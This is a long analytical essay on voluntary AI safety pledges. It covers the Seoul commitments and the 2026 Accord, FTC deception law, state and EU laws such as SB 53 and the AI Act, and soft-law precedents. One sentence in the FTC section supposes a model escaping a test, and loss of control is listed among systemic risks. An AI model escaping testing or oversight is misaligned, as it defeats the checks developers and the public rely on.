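The distinction between countermeasures and retorsion works well for companies. People can respond to a broken pledge by using freedoms they already have, but the breach doesn't release them from their own legal duties. If a supplier publishes a safety framework late, a customer may decline to renew its contract, but it can't refuse to pay for services it has already used.

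Governments have the most options. They can leave a company out of future summits, remove its name from a list they maintain, or propose legislation. They can also make safety a condition of public contracts, if they follow procurement law. They can't fine a company unless a statute allows it. Britain could stop offering to test a signatory's models, but that would be a poor sanction because it would leave the public less protected.

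Legislators can also demand information. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology inquiries that members of Congress plan to open after 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses and gain the power to subpoena. A congressional committee needs a legislative purpose for a subpoena but doesn't have to show that a company broke the law, so it could question executives about a broken pledge that no court would enforce.

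Besides leaving, a business customer such as a bank or hospital can ask its AI supplier to include the safety framework in their contract, with notice of any changes and a right to terminate if the supplier weakens it. The promise would then be legally binding, but only towards that customer. Individual users rarely have enough bargaining power to get such terms.

Staff are often the first to know about a breach. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported in May 2024 that it never received anything close to that share. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Employees may resign and voice their opinions, but confidentiality agreements limit what they can disclose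 unless whistleblower laws protect them.

Investors can refuse new funding, sell their shares if they are allowed to, or vote against directors. They can also sue if a company misleads them about something important when it sells shares. American courts often dismiss these lawsuits when the statement is generic. In 2019, for example, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a case based on the health insurer Cigna's general statements about integrity and compliance. A specific claim in a share prospectus that the company will halt a model above a stated threshold would be much riskier to get wrong.

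### How a voluntary pledge can become a deceptive claim

A company that uses a pledge to reassure consumers can make itself legally answerable for it without intending to be bound. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, applies a test that Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) describes in connection with AI. A company deceives people if:

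1. it makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead;
2. the people likely to be misled are consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances;
3. the matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their decisions.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. It compares what the company tells people with what it does. Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does* illustrates this with MoviePass, a cinema subscription service that advertised a film a day. The FTC alleged that MoviePass invalidated the passwords of 75,000 heavy users on a pretext. An AI company that advertised a safeguard its engineers had quietly switched off could face a similar allegation.

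The offence is making a misleading claim, not breaching the pledge. This distinction helps Anthropic, which stopped making its old claim when it announced that it was dropping its promise to pause. A company that secretly breaks its framework while still displaying it to customers has no such defence. A dangerous incident doesn't necessarily prove deception either. The FTC's 2026 proposal treats errors caused by technical limits differently from deliberate choices, and by the same reasoning, a model's escape from a test isn't by itself proof that the company lied about its safeguards.

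Soon after the 2023 White House commitments, a law-firm article, *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, argued that the FTC could enforce them. Senior officials of seven companies had publicly affirmed the eight principles at the White House, so the FTC could challenge those statements if they proved false or misleading to consumers. Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, has likewise suggested that the FTC might enforce the 2026 Accord.

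A safety pledge whose immediate audience is a government may not count as a pledge to consumers. The California Supreme Court faced a related question in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had defended its factories' working conditions in press releases and in letters to universities and newspapers. The court held that these statements could count as commercial speech, partly because they might influence people who buy shoes. Commercial speech has less constitutional protection than political speech. The parties settled in 2003, before any court decided whether the statements were false. A safety pledge that a company repeats on its product pages would be easier to classify as commercial speech than Nike's letters were.

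Materiality is harder to show for a promise about catastrophic risk. The FTC generally presumes that express claims are material, but a company could argue that its threshold for biological weapons doesn't influence anyone choosing a chatbot for recipes. A hospital buying the same company's model, however, might well care how the company manages severe risks.

Vagueness is the other weak point. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, argue that AI services' express claims about accuracy and fairness can't be grounds for a deception case. A safety threshold can be more definite than a claim to be fair, but many safety pledges are no easier to test.

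The Accord says the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticises this wording because nobody can prove such a statement false. Infosecurity Magazine's account is more favourable to enforcement, since it describes the signatories as committing to the measures even before any law requires them.

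A later meeting produced firmer promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, but only to "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But because the announcement came from the White House, the FTC would have a stronger case against a company that had repeated the promise to its own customers.

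Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a business that breaks a code of conduct it claims to follow can be found to have misled consumers. The commitment it broke must be "not aspirational but … firm" and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect a consumer's decision. The Seoul promise to publish a framework by a certain summit is firm and easy to verify, but the promise to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" is neither firm nor easy to verify.

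### Remedies and the FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC usually settles deception cases with an order that forbids the company to repeat the practice and often requires it to keep records, submit reports and accept outside assessments. It generally can't impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive claim under section 5 alone, but it can seek one if the company later violates the order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle allegations that it had violated that order. Other statutes and rules allow penalties or refunds sooner, and Mondaq's review of cases against digital businesses includes settlements of $100 million or more. For an AI company, an order to follow its published framework and report on it might matter more than the money.

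The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry began that summer, and ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that it concerns unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that it also covered METR.

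In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents, as first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* lists safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies among the subjects, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing materials. An investigator would need these documents to compare a company's claims with its conduct. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic pitched investors on its stock market listing the same day. These demands are steps in an investigation and do not establish that either company broke the law.

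The FTC's recent record suggests that a deception case is more likely to succeed at the agency than one based only on what a model can do. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could generate fake customer reviews, partly because the order burdened innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agency still promised to pursue companies that deceive consumers about their AI's capabilities. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had dissented from the original order. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* recounts Ferguson's argument that an "unfair" practice requires proof of substantial injury that people couldn't avoid. A deception case doesn't require that proof.

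It is doubtful that the FTC will use this power consistently. Formosa Deportiva's *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police* quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under Joe Biden, as saying that people should take reports of the inquiry "with a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson has said that the president decides what the agency does. Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in 2025, and Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* reports that the five-seat commission has only two members, both Republicans. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says is considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies.

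TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) points out that Section 5 leaves state laws against deceptive practices in force unless they conflict with it, so states don't have to wait for the FTC. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 for alleged violations of consumer protection law, a day before Engadget reported the FTC's demands.

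## Judging whether a pledge is likely to become law

The FTC can act on a broken AI pledge only if the company misled consumers, and a contract helps only the customer who negotiated it. A statute can require the same conduct from every company it covers, including those that never made the pledge. California and the EU have already turned some of the companies' Seoul promises into legal duties, but American legislators have so far left out the promise that would constrain the companies most.

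### Why anyone chooses soft law

States that need others to believe their commitments tend to choose hard law because the consequences of breaking it are worse. Hard law can also let a court or committee settle what the text leaves open. But governments bargain longer over binding text and find it difficult to change afterwards, according to earlier research collected in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010). Soft law is quicker to agree on and easier to revise when the facts are uncertain. Participants may also promise more when they don't have to worry about enforcement. Companies and campaign groups can write soft law themselves.

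Most of this applies to the Seoul commitments. In May 2024 nobody had a settled way to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The 16 companies came from six countries, whose governments would have needed years to agree on a treaty, if they agreed at all. The point about ambition may also explain paragraph IV, because a company can more easily promise not to develop a dangerous model "at all" if no court will enforce the promise. That is a reason to expect resistance to making the promise binding.

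Not every soft law text is meant to become hard law. The law professor Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal, whom Shaffer and Pollack quote, wrote that states sometimes design soft law as "a way station to harder legalization" but that it is often preferable on its own terms. The Seoul text contains no plan for a later law. Bengio and Hendrycks both expected regulation to follow, but neither was speaking for the companies.

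### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and Snidal helped to develop the usual way of measuring how hard a text is. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, use three scales:

1. Obligation is how far a commitment binds its parties legally.
2. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids.
3. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply it, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules.

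A text can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone outside the parties. The Helsinki Final Act is moderately precise but low on obligation and delegation. Commitments can also harden on one scale at a time. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules without giving an outside body much power to apply them.

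The Seoul text scores low on all three scales overall, though one or two clauses do better on precision.

| Scale | Seoul commitments | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low. The commitments are "voluntary", despite verbs such as "undertake" and "will" | A statute, or a contract that includes the promise |
| Precision | Mixed. The deadline for frameworks is exact, but "severe risks" and the thresholds are left to each company | A shared definition of severe risk and measurable thresholds |
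| Delegation | Almost none. Each company judges its own models | An auditor, regulator or court with power to check |

This makes Seoul softer than Helsinki, which was more precise and at least provided for a follow-up meeting.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately excluded from their measure how strict a rule is and whether anyone obeys it. A nonbinding declaration can require exactly the same conduct as a statute, and legislators can make a promise binding while weakening what it requires. Anyone who claims that a pledge has hardened therefore has to check both whether it became more like law and whether it kept its original requirements.

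### Three routes into law

A nonbinding text becomes law most directly when a treaty or statute copies it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 had no legal force. In 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted a covenant that turned many of the declaration's civil and political rights into treaty obligations, which took effect ten years later.

Lawmakers can also refer to a soft-law text in a binding rule without changing the text itself. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies founded in 1963, writes voluntary food standards. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement in force since 1995, a national food safety rule is presumed lawful if it conforms to those standards. This made the standards matter in trade disputes.

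This changed how governments behaved in the Codex. It had usually worked by consensus, but in 1995 it adopted standards for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions, while the United States and the EU were in a trade dispute over the same hormones. Shaffer and Pollack argue more generally that when soft law is linked to a binding regime, participants bargain more strategically and the soft law loses much of its flexibility. The same could happen to safety frameworks, because a company has a reason to make fewer commitments if it knows a regulator will enforce every one.

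The third route is through the courts. In a negligence case, a judge or jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. An industry's own standards are evidence of what careful companies do, but they don't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for losing their barges in a gale. The crews had missed the storm warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

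By that reasoning, a court could use the frameworks' shared rule on biological weapons as evidence against an AI company that released a model without safeguards, even if the company had never signed at Seoul. The court could also find that the usual safeguards weren't good enough. But a victim could sue only after suffering harm, and would have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented it.

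### Soft law as a way to resist hard law

Most earlier scholars treated hard and soft law as alternatives or as partners. Shaffer and Pollack's main contribution was to show that governments also use one against the other. The EU restricted genetically modified food and feared that WTO rules would count against it. It therefore pressed for new language in the Codex supporting its cautious approach, hoping to influence how WTO judges applied the binding rules. Environmental groups had promoted the precautionary principle through nonbinding declarations, and in the same period the United States opposed recognizing it as a rule of general international law.

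Shaffer and Pollack expect hard and soft law to reinforce each other when powerful states agree, and to undermine each other when those states disagree about who should bear the burdens. A soft-law text written to rival existing law can also lead to binding law. In the dispute over trade in films and other cultural goods, the EU and its allies obtained a nonbinding UNESCO declaration in 2001 and then a binding convention in 2005. Unlike WTO law, the convention provides only voluntary conciliation for disputes.

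Their theory is mostly about states, but companies can use a version of the same strategy. A company that faces a strict bill can point to its voluntary pledge and argue that the bill is unnecessary. A government that dislikes regulation can make the same argument on companies' behalf. A critic could see the 2026 White House Accord that way, because the administration obtained it while trying to override state AI laws. The Seoul text, however, is a poor example of successful resistance, because California enacted its frontier law only 16 months later.

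### Pesticides, Chernobyl and disinformation

In the early 1980s, chemical companies in rich countries could legally export pesticides that their own governments had banned. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985, after governments removed a draft clause that would have required the importing country's prior consent. Developing countries and campaigners kept pressing for a consent requirement, and manufacturers came to see one as better than a ban on exports. In 1989 the FAO and the UN Environment Programme added a voluntary consent procedure to their guidelines.

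The procedure was simple enough to run without a treaty. When a government banned or severely restricted a listed type of chemical for health or environmental reasons, the two agencies sent the other governments a summary of the evidence. Each importing government then decided whether to accept future shipments, and exporting governments were supposed to make their companies comply with the decision. The European Community made participation binding on its members in 1992. The Rio summit that year called for a binding international instrument by 2000, if possible.

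When treaty negotiations began in 1996, officials in well over 100 countries had already worked with the procedure, and the two agencies had a list of chemicals and a staff. Governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention in 1998 with 27 chemicals on its initial list, all carried over from the voluntary scheme, and it entered into force in 2004. Experience with the voluntary scheme seems to have made agreement easier, because governments could see what they were accepting.

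The convention also made it harder to list a chemical. A ban in one country could start the voluntary process, but the treaty normally requires notifications from countries in two different regions before a chemical becomes a candidate. Governments must then agree by consensus to list it, and a few have used this rule to keep chrysotile asbestos off the list since 2006.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also had a text ready for nuclear accidents, a set of guidelines published in January 1985 on which accidents a state should report to its neighbours and what information it should give. The guidelines had no legal force. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told nobody abroad for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station set off radiation alarms and Sweden asked for an explanation.

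Government experts met in Vienna that July and drafted a convention on early notification in four weeks. States adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later. Governments suddenly wanted a treaty because of the disaster, and they could write one so fast partly because of the guidelines. But the convention doesn't require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers agreed to report only voluntarily.

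The EU's disinformation code began in 2018, when Facebook, Google, Twitter and others promised to act against fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent. Two years later the European Commission complained that the companies' reports were inconsistent and that it had no good way to measure results. A longer code with 44 commitments followed in June 2022.

Under the Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted that October, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and following a code of conduct is one way to show they have done so. The Commission formally recognised the disinformation code under the Act in February 2025, and the recognition took effect in July. Joining is still voluntary, but independent auditors must check whether a platform that joined has kept its commitments. Twitter left in 2023, and Google told the Commission in January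 2025 that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube.

| Soft text | Harder text | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Consent procedure for chemicals, 1989 | Rotterdam Convention, adopted in 1998 and in force in 2004 | 9 years to adoption, 15 to entry into force |
| IAEA accident guidelines, January 1985 | Notification convention, September 1986 | 20 months |
| EU disinformation code, 2018 | Recognition under the Digital Services Act, 2025 | Nearly 7 years |

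The three texts became law for different reasons. Officials were already running a procedure for one, a disaster prompted another, and a new statute had a place for the third, which was an existing code. For an AI pledge, the equivalents would be a working system of outside checks, a serious accident, and a law that needs technical detail.

### Why these cases overstate the odds

Rotterdam and Chernobyl appear in discussions of soft law because both ended in treaties. Someone who studies only such cases will conclude that soft law usually becomes law. Estimating the odds fairly would require taking every pledge made in a given year and counting how many later became law. The Rio forest principles of 1992 have still not led to a global forest treaty, and the Helsinki Final Act is still a political commitment after half a century. Abbott and colleagues declined to predict that rules tend to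 become more legalised. In their examples, the whaling regime stayed at about the same level of legalisation and exchange-rate rules became softer.

Successful cases also make the soft text look more influential than it was. After Chernobyl, governments would probably have wanted a notification treaty even without the IAEA's guidelines. In China, Singer reports, an industry alliance produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and the recommendations became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But a government ministry guided the alliance. Officials may already have wanted the rules and used the pledge to prepare companies for them, in which case the pledge was an early sign of regulation more than a cause of it.

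The Seoul commitments can't have caused the EU's AI Act, because the EU's member states gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the British and South Korean governments announced the commitments. The commitments could have influenced the more detailed code that experts wrote afterwards.

California provides better evidence that voluntary practice led to law. In SB 53, the legislature found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. However, part of that practice began before the Seoul commitments.

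### What became of the Seoul promises

The EU used the method of reference. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to satisfy the Commission in another way. Nine of the 20 Seoul companies had signed at least the safety chapter by August 2025.

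California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, came closer to copying companies' pledges into law. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely, with a start date of January 2027.

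| Seoul promise | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Send it to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary where this is needed to manage risk | Publish it and comply with it | As in California |
| Set thresholds for severe risk | Set measurable tiers, including one the model has not reached | Describe the thresholds and how the company assesses them | As in California |
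| Secure unreleased model weights | Meet a stated security goal | Describe the security measures | As in California |
| Report on a model's capabilities and limits | Report to the AI Office before release | Publish a report, with a summary of the risk assessment, by the time of release | As in California |
| Explain the role of outsiders | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part | As in California |
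| Do not develop or deploy above the thresholds | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | No such rule | In the 2025 bill for deployment, then removed |

The commitments became more precise as they became more binding. The Code always treats four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Both definitions settle cases that the words "severe risks" leave open. The Code, as quoted by METR, also requires a tier that the model has not reached, so a company cannot keep a framework whose thresholds its models have all passed.

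Lawmakers added a duty to report accidents, which the Seoul commitments lacked almost entirely. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. Under the EU Code, the limit ranges from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

None of these three laws includes the promises to prioritise research on societal risks or to help address "the world's greatest challenges", as AGORA reproduces the wording. A legislator would struggle to write a workable offence for failing at either. SB 53 also has no equivalent to the promise to seek home governments' input on thresholds. The promise to help people recognise AI-generated content became law in separate statutes.

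Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, says her federal bill would replace it, along with the California and New York laws.

### The promise not to deploy

California's legislators tried to make a version of paragraph IV law. SB 1047, which they passed in 2024, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, left the ban out of his later bill, SB 53. New York's bill contained a similar ban when the legislature passed it, but the amendments removed it. Technology companies and trade groups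 had lobbied against SB 1047 and the New York bill.

So American lawmakers made only the duty to explain a legal requirement, leaving the duty to stop voluntary. SB 53 can still make a promise to stop enforceable, because a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its own framework. If it writes that it will not deploy a model above some threshold, it breaks the law by deploying one. Most of the frameworks METR compared contain such a condition. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

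The weakness of SB 53 is that the company decides what to promise. It can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its strictest promises in another document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, it dropped its general pledge to pause, which was in the voluntary document. Anthropic gave other reasons for that decision, and nothing suggests it was avoiding SB 53, but any company could use the same arrangement to limit what a state can enforce.

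The promise has moved closest to binding law in the EU. Signatories of the Code agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. If they don't, they must take steps such as holding the model back or recalling it. The company still makes the first judgement, much as it does under the Seoul commitments. But the AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose fines. The EU ranks much higher on Abbott and colleagues' scale of delegation, because under the Seoul commitments only the company can decide that its model is too dangerous.

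### Congress and the state laws

For most of the period since Seoul, Washington has put more effort into stopping state laws than into passing its own, mainly through pre-emption, by which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. House Republican leaders then tried and failed to insert pre-emption into the annual defence bill, an attempt Kleinman criticised in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes a third plan, to attach pre-emption to bills on children's online safety.

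Donald Trump also tried to act without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that the plan lacked strong accountability for AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued throughout that neither the president nor an agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

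The first serious attempt to combine pre-emption with safety duties came in June. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, released a 269-page draft that would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish a safety framework, disclose the results of risk assessments before each release and undergo an independent audit every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft took its $500 million revenue threshold and its figures for a catastrophe, 50 people and $1 billion, from SB 53, the state law that had turned companies' voluntary practice of publishing safety frameworks into a requirement.

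The two sponsors later moved the rules for frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports. Neither Ripon Advance nor Saxena lists a ban on releasing a dangerous model among the duties.

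As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state ban on releasing dangerous models arguably falls outside all three areas, though a developer would surely contest that. The industry wants one national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a trade group's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions.

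The terms changed after Democrats won both houses in the November elections. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but letting states keep or pass stricter ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

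Passage is still far from certain. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 usually needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto a bill. Of the duties under discussion, audits look most likely to become law. In September, Saxena reported that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, had said disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. A federal audit requirement would go well beyond the companies' promise in Seoul to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved.

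The duty to stop has fewer supporters. Lau and colleagues mention a business group, the Leadership Now Project, that wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. If Congress adopted that idea, a public body would make the decision that paragraph IV leaves to each company.

### Whether the companies wrote their own rules

Some critics think this history shows large companies writing the rules for everyone else. The leading developers already had safety teams and published frameworks when legislators started drafting, so laws that require both demand little new work from them, while a new competitor would have to build everything from scratch. FTC chairman Ferguson has described the leading labs' safety campaign as an attempt to build a moat around their businesses. The 2026 Accord strengthens this suspicion because its signatories suggested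 that its measures might later become law.

The costs don't fall quite as this argument predicts. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act covers only those that train models above 10^26 operations, so a start-up is mostly exempt until it is large enough to hire compliance staff. The big companies also haven't acted together. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and Meta refused to sign the EU Code.

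The objection is more convincing about what the laws leave out. Companies that write the first version of a rule strongly influence what later seems normal. In the United States, the practices that became compulsory were largely ones the leading developers had already adopted, and legislators dropped the proposed ban on releasing dangerous models from both state bills after industry opposition. That doesn't prove the companies planned this outcome, because a legislator short of time and technical staff will copy a working practice no matter who invented it. The fate of the audit and halting proposals in the next Congress will be better evidence. If the large developers accept outside auditors with full access to their records, it will be hard to argue that the law only repeats what they were already doing.

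## Judging whether a pledge is likely to weaken or lapse

No American law requires an AI company to promise to withhold a dangerous model, so that part of the Seoul text depends on companies continuing to keep their word. Other industries have made voluntary pledges for decades, and researchers have tracked some of them long enough to see how many lasted.

A pledge can weaken or lapse in several ways. A company can openly withdraw, as Twitter did from the EU's disinformation code in 2023. It can rewrite the pledge to require less, as Anthropic did when it dropped its general promise to pause. It can also leave the text unchanged and quietly fail to do what it promised. OpenAI's promise of 20% of computing power to a safety team is a likely example, since Fortune's sources said the team never got close to that share.

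In the last form, a company drops a pledge without announcing it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of the airline Finnair, which had an emissions target for 2020. When that year came, its financial statements didn't mention the target, and Finnair had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

Reporters tend to notice when a company withdraws a pledge, but companies don't announce that they have stopped mentioning one. A list of famous broken pledges will therefore contain too many withdrawals relative to pledges that were quietly dropped. To estimate how often pledges weaken or lapse, researchers need to start with all the pledges that companies made and find out what happened to each.

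### What became of 1,041 climate targets

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, came close to doing this for corporate climate targets that ended in 2020. They used CDP, a database to which companies report their emissions and targets. They kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either a company's direct emissions or the emissions from energy it bought.

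Of the 1,041 companies, 633 (60.8%) met their target, 88 (8.5%) missed it and 320 (30.7%) had not disclosed an outcome by 2021. Counting only the companies with a known result would put the success rate at 88%.

Jiang and colleagues worked out some of the missing results from the companies' own emissions figures. Of the companies whose vanished target was an absolute cut in emissions, 63% would have missed it. If that rate held for all 320 companies with vanished targets, about 290 companies would have failed in total, or 28%, more than three times the disclosed rate. This is a rough extrapolation, because the other vanished targets may have been easier or harder to meet.

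Some companies whose 2020 emissions targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones for a later year, so a disappearance didn't always mean failure. As a group, the companies whose targets disappeared cut emissions about as much as those that succeeded, but they had been behind schedule in earlier years more often than the successful companies. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% of these companies dropped the target in 2020.

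Companies that missed a target faced almost no consequences. Only three of the 88 failures appeared in the news, and Jiang and colleagues found no coverage of targets disappearing. They also found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Yet media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when companies first announced their targets, so a company could benefit from a promise even if it later broke it.

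The three companies in the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Around the time of the coverage, shares in Kraft Heinz did 5.8% worse than expected and shares in FedEx 4.2% worse, though two cases can't establish a cause. Jiang and colleagues worry that honest companies may suffer more than those that hide a failure. AI companies face the same incentive to hide failures. Critics could quote at length from Anthropic's explanation of its policy change, but they had nothing to quote from a signatory that never published a framework.

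The climate figures probably make companies in general look better at keeping pledges than they are, because those that report to CDP are already more willing than most to disclose. Climate targets also have a number and a date, which most of the Seoul promises lack, so a dropped AI promise would be harder to spot. But there are only 20 Seoul signatories, and many people are watching them. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with more media coverage of their emissions met their targets more often and dropped them less often.

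The effect of the targets is also unclear, because a company that met its target might have cut its emissions anyway, for example by replacing old equipment. Measuring the effect requires comparing companies that made a promise with those that didn't.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt. As with the Seoul commitments, each company set its own targets and judged its own progress. By 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

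King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using the emissions reports that American law requires from factories. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of war gas counted far more than a pound of food colouring.

Large factories emit more than small ones, so King and Lenox estimated the emissions to expect from a facility of a given size, separately for each year and each branch of the industry. They used the formula E* = α + β₁s + β₂s², where E* is the expected emissions and s is the number of employees. A facility's score was its actual emissions minus E*. They averaged these scores for each company and measured how much the average improved from one year to the next.

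Companies that polluted more than others in the same sector were more likely to be members. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler models they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox used a stricter test that allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends heavily on the few companies that joined late or left early, so King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but they were more confident that it did no good, at least for toxic emissions.

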